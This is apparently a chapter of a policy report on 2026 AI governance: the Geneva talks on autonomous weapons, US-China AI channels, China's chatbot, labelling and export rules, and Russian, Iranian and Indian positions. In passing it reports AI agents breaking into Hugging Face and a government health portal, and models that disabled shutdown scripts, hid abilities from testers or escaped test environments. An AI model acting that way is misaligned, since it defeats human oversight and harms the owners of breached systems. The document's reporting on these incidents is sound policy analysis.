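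On 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda in a dispute about the European Union's right to speak as an observer, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that the members never formally adopted an agenda or rules and spent the whole week in informal talks. He partly blamed the EU, which he said many delegations see as hypocritical because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran.

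The procedural block is therefore weak evidence about Russia's view of AI. Russia has raised this complaint since at least 2023 and may mainly want to stop European criticism of its war. Its actions later in the week are more informative, because by then the dispute was about the weapons.

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament talks, reconstructed the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By the middle of the week, the number in favour of a binding instrument had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The proposal then became weaker at almost every stage:

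| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol |
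| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2:00 draft left open whether the instrument would be binding, so it no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia still rejected it, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The majority agreed to remove both phrases.

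Løvold and most of the people he quotes want a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. Thöni told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". He expects the work, which will take place in 2027 and 2028, to establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate. He called the mandate a "concrete result" in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any member can still veto making the final instrument binding.

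The American role is harder to separate from the Russian one. AFP reports that both countries are reluctant to be constrained. Løvold writes that both gradually weakened the text, as they had the expert group's report in September, and that both got what they wanted. But he attributes the final refusal to Russia alone. The United States may never have had to decide whether to block the 2:00 draft by itself.

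### What China, India and Iran did in Geneva

Reports of the conference name few other opponents. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and The News International adds Israel. Neither outlet says that China, India or Iran fought binding rules, nor does Løvold.

That is only weak evidence that the three supported such rules. When a treaty's members decide by consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can avoid blame by keeping quiet while another government blocks it.

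China has for years favoured restraint in principle without committing itself to a date or a text. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, its ambassador urged great powers to "exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum and said that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China can decide for itself when that is, so its position leaves it free to negotiate or hold back. Two months later it abstained on the General Assembly resolution that mentioned future negotiations.

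Judging by its votes, India's opposition appears to have softened, but abstaining or staying neutral in New York is a much weaker step than accepting a protocol. Iran has abstained steadily, which is even weaker evidence of what it would accept. Both governments give their own reasons for caution, which differ from Russia's.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and with cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008 (the Oslo Process). Rauf told Deen that a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on whether the next two years produce anything useful and whether the majority has the will to act. The states that matter most would probably not join such a treaty. China, Russia, Iran, India and the United States have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.

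### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither explained what it required of each military or offered the other a way to check compliance.

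Such a statement settles little, as the American vote of December 2025 shows. About a year after affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the United States opposed a UN demand for human control over nuclear command systems. The UN text covered more than that decision, including the computers and communications that supply a president with information, and it came with a call for nuclear disarmament. The United States also had a different president by then. The vote does not prove that the United States abandoned the Lima commitment, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether it had.

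The two governments went further in September 2026 with the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz reported that the White House fact sheet announcing them did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The two governments would still have to settle what kind of AI incident would count as a trigger, and specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. This has already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle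 Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a warning about nuclear command systems, or anything equally critical, should quickly reach both leaders. The distinction matters because a government that detects an intrusion may not know which it is seeing.

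Even this modest arrangement requires some transparency. Triolo points out that each government would need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it never received. The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. He expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning about an accident may reveal what the system involved can do, which is a smaller version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe with inspections.

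Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That fits the models of rivalry, in which a close race makes restraint harder. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

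### The unwritten understanding at Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, covers far more than the Lima statement. But the evidence for it is much weaker, because its content comes from a CNBC interview with Bessent, not a published text.

Taken literally, the understanding would keep humans involved in every military decision, so a state that followed it could hardly use autonomous weapons, which attack targets that no human has selected. Yet on the same day, in Geneva, members of the CCW were putting the proposal to negotiate binding rules on these weapons into square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The United States was among those weakening the proposal. Either Trump and Xi meant something much looser than Bessent's words suggest, for example that a human approves an operation as a whole, or the American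 government is willing to say things in private talks that it will not write into a treaty.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that he agrees with the principle but wants clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. Without them, he argues, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He adds that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that wants speed has a reason to limit the time a person spends on each decision, and the Shenzhen understanding sets no minimum for that time and doesn't specify what the person must know.

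The talks count against the claim that China would refuse any agreement on AI. David Sacks said in September that China had already rejected slowing down, and within weeks China had agreed to a dialogue, a channel and, by Bessent's account, a principle on military use. But none of these would slow AI development in either country, so Sacks could be right that China would refuse a limit on pace, as Trump has.

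Dodge and Hochberg expect China to seek agreements in order to exploit them. But an incident channel gives China little to exploit, because it transfers no technology and the United States gives up nothing by answering a call.

### How far each state has climbed

China and the United States have agreed to notify each other of AI incidents, the first step toward restraint, but the channel for these notices was not yet in use when Bessent described it. Russia, Iran and India are not part of the arrangement.

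None of the five has accepted an international duty to publish safety tests.

The states differ most on limits on military use. China and the United States have affirmed in writing the principle of human control over nuclear decisions, and have apparently extended it to other military decisions, though not in writing. As parties to the CCW, China, India, Russia and the United States have also let the Geneva mandate pass. Russia ensured that the mandate contained no promise to negotiate and no mention of prohibitions. Iran has mostly abstained.

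UN members have never voted on a cap on training or a halt to frontier development, and none of the five governments has agreed to either. The voting record is therefore not direct evidence of whether they would accept the limits that would most affect who leads in AI.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it carries no penalty and binds nobody. Most votes in the UN General Assembly come close to that. One sign is that support falls as the commitment becomes stronger. In December 2025, 164 of the 177 states that voted (93%) backed a resolution that mentioned future negotiations. In November 2026, 98 of the 128 parties at a conference (about 77%) backed a binding instrument. The comparison is rough because the two groups of states differ. Still, many governments were willing to go beyond cheap talk, though several of those with the most advanced weapons were not.

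Governments also favor limits that would mainly restrain other countries. The United Nations reported that on the day of the 2025 AI votes, only the United States and Israel voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, and that members urged work on a draft treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia had introduced in 2008. Only Russia voted against a resolution supporting the ban on anti-personnel mines. Neither Russia's vote for limits in space nor the American vote against them is good evidence of how peaceful either country is.

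A government that votes against a popular, non-binding text accepts some embarrassment to do so, but it does not always act as it voted. Britain and France voted against a text on nuclear command and still follow the practice it recommends. Russia's votes do match its conduct in Geneva, where it used its veto. The prediction that it would refuse limits has been accurate, at least on autonomous weapons.

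China's position is harder to judge because it has rarely had to choose between accepting a binding rule and blocking one. It has abstained when it could, and in Geneva it did not have to block a rule itself because Russia and the United States were already resisting one. If Russia dropped its objections during the talks of 2027 and 2028, China, India and the United States would each have to accept a text or block it openly.

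## What China says about AI risk and what it requires of its own developers

China's leaders can limit AI at home without another country's consent, so if they believe their own warnings about its dangers, their domestic rules should reflect that. Those rules are better evidence of what they believe than their votes on nonbinding texts.

### Official statements

In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", apparently a complaint about American chip controls. His first recommendation, ahead of safety, was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" for innovation and open source. He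 proposed no limit on how capable models may become or how fast developers may improve them.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements of this kind. MIRI is an American organisation that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, and it selected statements that suggest China would cooperate. The memo quotes Xi on human control but omits his complaint about national security. Some of the quotations come from senior officials. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". The bluntest warnings, about human extinction, come from scientists such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.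 The memo is good evidence that Chinese officials keep raising the subject, but it can't show how they weigh the danger against growth.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's Foreign Ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and criticised blocs that hold other countries back. In an action plan of July 2025, China called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Neither document committed China to any limit on AI or to inspections.

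The World AI Cooperation Organization grew out of this diplomacy. Its founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Xi presented it as a way to meet developing countries' needs, and in the same speech offered them 5,000 training places over five years. Dodge and Hochberg plausibly suspect that China wants to write the rules. They also expect China to acquire technology, but so far it is mainly offering technology to countries that have less.

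Amodei's September call for a slowdown tested these statements. But his essay also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun first answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The next day, in a fuller reply that appears in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

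Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, so David Sacks went beyond what the ministry had said when he claimed that China had "already rejected" one. Sacks may still have been right about China's attitude. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Amodei's terms would have kept China behind, so the hostile reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit on equal terms.

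The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He described AI as a new area of great-power rivalry and called for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to China's infrastructure. An official who fears foreign AI may conclude that his own country needs more AI.

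### What a public chatbot has to pass

China's main rule on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the Chinese public must register it and pass a safety assessment if the service could influence public opinion, a condition that in practice covers almost any chatbot. The regulator in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices online speech.

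1. The developer checks its training data. It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items from the whole collection and must find at least 96% of them acceptable.

2. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and reviewers must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable.

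3. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set that it should not answer, and no more than 5% in a set that it should. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by blocking politics altogether.

4. The developer sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model itself and forwards the application to the national regulator.

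5. The CAC publishes the names of approved services. The developer must keep monitoring the service and retrain or adjust the model if it produces banned material.

The numbers come from a technical document that TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued in 2024. A national standard with similar tests replaced it in 2025. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 2024 document also advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but set no pass mark for these risks.

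Registration can delay a public release by months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the regulator approved the first services. But the rule exempts anyone who develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The final version of the rule added this exemption to the regulator's first draft and softened the draft's requirement that all output be true and accurate.

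A second set of rules, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The company that generates the content must add one label that people can see or hear and hide another in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if they find it or suspect that the content is AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

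The rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, came into force in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). The draft that the CAC published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users after two hours that they were talking to a machine, watch for emotional dependence, and hand the conversation to a human employee if a user threatened suicide. Children would have needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The draft also repeated the usual bans on content that endangers national security.

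All three sets of rules regulate what the public sees and how a product treats its users. A model that passes every test could still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

### The voluntary side

The more extreme risks appear mainly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which makes recommendations but carries no penalties. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how its warnings developed. In the first edition, in September 2024, the committee said it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In the 2025 edition, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and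 the abuse of open-source models.

The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out during the September dispute. It warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. These examples closely resemble Palisade's results with OpenAI's o3 and the break-in at Hugging Face, so Chinese specialists and some Americans who want a slowdown are worried about the same events.

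But the framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese official who promises to work on "AI safety" may therefore mean securing that supply as well as keeping models under control.

The research group Concordia AI reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Officials may have become more worried since. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

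Chinese regulators have gone furthest beyond regulating content with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies told developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world. If the standard includes tests that a dangerous agent could fail, it will be evidence against the view that China regulates only speech.

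In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation covering the whole life of an AI model, including data and computing power, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. He said developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods for companies and continued support for open AI until 2030.

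In December 2024 seventeen Chinese developers signed safety commitments of their own through an industry alliance. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a state research institute led twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in launching a pact on AI agents. Its eight measures include better security and internal oversight, but also faster deployment of agents in manufacturing and commerce, so it is hardly a promise to hold back.

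#### What developers disclose

Chinese developers vary in how much they publish about dangerous capabilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework with Concordia that requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva. Commercial developers have disclosed less. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish a policy on severe risks by February 2025, but missed the deadline. In a December 2025 index of safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades in the D range. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also received grades in that range.

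Many Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can learn a good deal about them by downloading and testing them, without the developers' help. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But the training data and code usually remain private, and a company can keep its most capable model to itself. Openness also makes restraint harder because, as TC260's drafters acknowledge, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

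China's counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks announced at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the launch a critical data point on China's evolving debate about AI safety. CnAISDA's leaders, who would talk to foreign safety institutes, include Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, both of whom have warned of existential risks. CnAISDA is an association of existing bodies, and neither it nor the British institute has the legal power to make a company hand over a model. But the British institute is part of the government and has tested leading models by agreement with their developers.

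### The draft export controls

In October 2026 China came closer to regulating capability itself. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, most of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

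- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The first threshold matches the one in California's frontier AI law. ChinaTalk reported that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters.

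The ministries would ban some exports completely. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the banned category includes AI that is very good at running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. Releases of open models in the licensed category would get automatic approval, but the banned category has no such exception. If officials treat publishing a model's weights as an export, a Chinese developer could not openly release a model with these abilities. That would limit the spread of dangerous AI more strictly than any American federal rule on open models.

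China's draft export controls would not stop a developer from building a frontier model or using it in China. The Commerce Ministry said it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But ChinaTalk judges that the rules on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, and the same draft covers solar panels and gene therapies. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models early. Colville thinks the priority is to monitor exports, while the ministries gain the power to delay or block them later.

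Put side by side, the measures limit very different things:

| Measure | Legal force | What it restricts | Does it cap what a developer may build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot registration | Binding | Public release and content | No |
| Content labels | Binding | Unmarked AI content | No |
| Rules on human-like services | Binding | Product design | No |
| Guidelines on agents | Official guidance, mandatory standard in drafting | Agents that users cannot stop | No |
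| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Nothing directly | No |
| Export controls | Draft, but exporters must already register | Transfers abroad | No |

### The argument from regime control

Some people expect the Chinese government to restrain AI more firmly than a democracy would, because the Communist Party fears any technology that might escape its control. No court or opposition party can stop it from restraining a company.

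The Chinese government has intervened against companies before, at considerable cost to business. It stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 after he criticised financial regulators, and in 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government barred Manus executives from leaving the country and then forced the companies to undo the deal. In the United States, by contrast, the president rejected a slowdown that several heads of AI companies had asked for.

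The argument shows that China could restrain its developers if its leaders wanted to, but it is less convincing about what they want. A chatbot that criticises the party threatens its rule immediately, while a model that helps the army find weaknesses in foreign networks might seem to strengthen it. AI also improves the party's tools for censorship. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how it can help platforms detect coded language and identify sensitive posts before they spread. So the same fear of losing control could lead Chinese leaders to limit some systems and speed up others.

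China's goals for AI leadership are another reason for doubt. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The current five-year plan aims to raise the adoption of smart devices and AI agents from 40% in 2025 to more than 90% in 2030, although planners have not explained how they measure adoption. Local officials who must meet such targets have little reason to report that an agent is unsafe.

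China's domestic rules apply to services for the public and largely exclude military use. In this respect China resembles democracies, since the European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems. The draft export list includes frontier agents for military and sensitive government work, which suggests that officials expect China to have agents of this kind that are worth protecting.

Wang, a human rights researcher, makes a different objection. Companies, courts, journalists and campaigners put pressure on AI policy in the United States, but the Chinese state has dismantled most of the independent groups that could do so in China. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned about surveillance and a proposed digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. The scarcity of public criticism in China is therefore poor evidence that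 people agree with its AI policy.

Wang acknowledges that some criticism gets through. People discuss scams and job losses online, and a court ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over his job. But the state decides which complaints to act on. Anthropic's researchers could publicly warn in September that AI might escape human control. A Chinese engineer with similar fears about his employer would risk much more by speaking out, so China's leaders may learn about a dangerous model later than they should.

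Because of government control, Chinese negotiators can speak for the whole state in talks on an international agreement, and companies would probably obey a limit that the party truly wanted. But that control also means few people in China could object if the party quietly dropped the limit, so it would last only as long as the leaders wanted it. This is the weakness one would expect from research on personalist rule.

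Democracies have been at least as willing as China to regulate the worst dangers of AI. According to GCSP, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control, and the European Union requires the makers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks. China has stricter rules on speech and on releasing chatbots, but it has so far mostly left catastrophic risks to voluntary documents. The promised legislation could change that.

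### General AI or wide use

How much China would give up by accepting a limit on AI depends on what it is trying to build. If its leaders are racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, a cap on training would threaten their main goal. They would give up less if they mostly want factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

The Chinese government's central AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through existing industries, and the five-year targets measure adoption. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di contrasts this practical approach with an American quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass human abilities. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, agrees in her introduction to his essay that China's leaders so far seem to favour the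 pragmatic approach. But she also sees something messianic in Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems.

China's restrictions on chip purchases support this reading. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have let them buy every chip they could get. But the chip was fairly weak, and officials may have cared more about security or about building up Chinese suppliers for a longer race.

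The laboratories have higher ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a step towards systems that surpass humans. Alibaba now plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, up to five times the size at which the new export controls would apply. Wang argues that Chinese companies build the technology and the state decides what it is for. If so, the founders' ambitions matter less than those of their American counterparts. But the state has encouraged their work and has not told them to stop.

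The emphasis on wide use could also result from scarce computing power. Chinese developers have much less of it than American ones, so they are best placed to sell cheap models for practical tasks. If they had more chips, the leadership might become more interested in a race. Promoting wide use is also a way of competing, since Di himself wants China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt its AI.

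On balance, the public evidence suggests that the government mainly wants AI to be widely used and that several leading laboratories are trying to build AGI. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret state programme. The two aims may also converge, because agents that can run a factory or an office need many of the abilities that AGI would have.

If this reading is right, China's response would depend heavily on the kind of limit. A pause on deploying agents would conflict directly with the 2030 target. A cap on training at 10²⁶ operations would let Chinese developers use about five times as much compute as they have used for any released model, and the leading American companies would reach it first. China might well accept such a cap, but would be much more likely to reject one that froze both countries at their current levels.

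## Why Russia, Iran and India resist outside limits on AI

Russia, Iran and India do not train models near the frontier, so a cap on training would stop nothing they are doing now. Their objections are mostly about military AI, access to technology and who writes the rules. They give their reasons in working papers and in explanations of vote, which are short speeches in which delegates explain their votes. A government can easily say in public that a rule is unfair to poorer countries, but it is unlikely to say that it fears what its own citizens might learn. Official reasons therefore tend to understate any motive that comes from authoritarian rule.

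### Russia

Russia mainly argues that existing law already covers AI weapons. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break the law. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new bans or restrictions on AI weapons, or for adapting existing law to them.

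The existing law has gaps, however. India, Iran and the United States have never ratified the 1977 agreement, so its duty to review weapons does not bind them. Russia has ratified it but in 2019 withdrew its acceptance of the commission that the agreement created to investigate serious violations.

Russia accepts that people must control AI weapons, but wants each state to decide how. Its submission allows control without direct supervision, such as through limits on the types of target, the area or the duration of an attack. Either a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene. By this standard, a drone that chose its own target within an approved area could still count as under human control.

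Russia (2026) developed these arguments in a working paper for the June talks on military AI in Geneva. It dismissed "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective ideas with no basis in law, yet listed greater reliability among its own methods of human control. Russia seems to object to other countries using such standards to judge its weapons. It asked who would decide whether a state's use of AI was "responsible", and argued that Western states promote the concept to protect their lead. In Russia's view, those states would keep "complete freedom of action" while holding back countries they consider undesirable.

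This complaint has some basis, since the first summit on responsible military AI excluded Russia and Western export controls limit the chips it can buy. But Russia's delegate told the UN in November 2025 that the resolution on military AI promoted an "exclusively Western approach" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that 167 states went on to support the resolution.

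Russia also argues that AI makes weapons more accurate and so protects civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum tests this claim against the war in Ukraine and concludes that Russia's drones have made civilians less safe. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024.

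Some of the drones that Mako discusses trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. The pilot can watch and call off the attack until the last moment, so these drones easily meet Russia's standard for human control, but Russian pilots have used them to hunt civilians. This is strong evidence against relying on Russia to apply the existing law in good faith. It is weaker evidence about whether autonomous weapons would kill more civilians, because people chose these targets.

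The war gives Russia an obvious reason to refuse a ban on weapons it might want at the front, but Russia's legal position is older than the full-scale invasion. Russia had already called the existing rules sufficient in a paper for the 2021 review conference, two months before the invasion.

Russia's domestic policy also favours growth over restraint. In 2024 Russia revised its 2019–2030 national AI strategy to target at least one exaflop of supercomputing power (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030, up from less than a tenth of that in 2022. The largest American AI data centres already have far more. A 2020 law lets companies test new digital products, including AI, with some of the usual rules suspended. In 2022 the armed forces adopted their own policy on AI weapons, which Mako describes as internal guidance on human accountability.

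Russia has offered to keep talking, but has not said what would persuade it to accept a binding limit. In its 2026 paper, it proposed more work in the CCW's expert group and in the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations. It also proposed that states share information about military AI "exclusively on a voluntary basis" and not discuss bans until all states agree on basic definitions. Under that condition, Russia can delay any discussion of bans indefinitely by rejecting the definitions.

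### Iran

Iran's legal view is almost the opposite of Russia's. In the November 2025 debate, its delegate said it was too early to claim that international law fully applies to AI. He wanted an inclusive study before states decided whether they needed more law. This position leaves more room for new rules than Russia's, although Iran shares Russia's dislike of the term "responsible" AI, which it considers selective and restrictive.

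Iran's main complaint is that other countries deny it technology. In *Statement Under Agenda Item 5, 6, 7 of the Conference on Disarmament*, Dehghani (2026), Iran's deputy ambassador in Geneva, called on states to reject any attempt to "monopolize such technologies in the hands of a limited number of States". Dehghani said that developing countries have a right to new technology and that talks about its risks must also cover technology transfer.

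This complaint reflects Iran's own experience. American sanctions bar the sale of advanced AI chips to Iran, which cannot make them itself, and UN sanctions over its nuclear programme returned in September 2025. Iran has far too little compute to train a frontier model, so a cap on training would have little effect on it for now. But if the cap came with tighter controls on chips, Iran might never catch up.

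Iran's strength is in weapons that need very little compute. Its Shahed-136 drone flies to coordinates entered before launch and costs far less than a cruise missile. Iran began supplying these drones to Russia in 2022, and Russia now builds its own version. In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported finding a small Nvidia computer, of a kind sold for robots, in a newer model. It could help the drone recognise targets.

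A cap on training frontier models would not affect drones like these, but a ban on autonomous weapons might. Cheap drones are one of the few ways Iran can strike stronger enemies, so it has a military reason to be wary of such a ban.

The nuclear dispute has also shaped how Iran's leaders think about AI. In August 2024 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the government to master the technology. He warned that powerful countries would one day set up an AI agency like the IAEA, and that others would then need permission to use AI.

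Khamenei died in the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026. Iran's ambassador, Bahreini, called the attack "unprovoked and unlawful" (*Statement before the Plenary of the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). In the war that followed, American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). They struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage.

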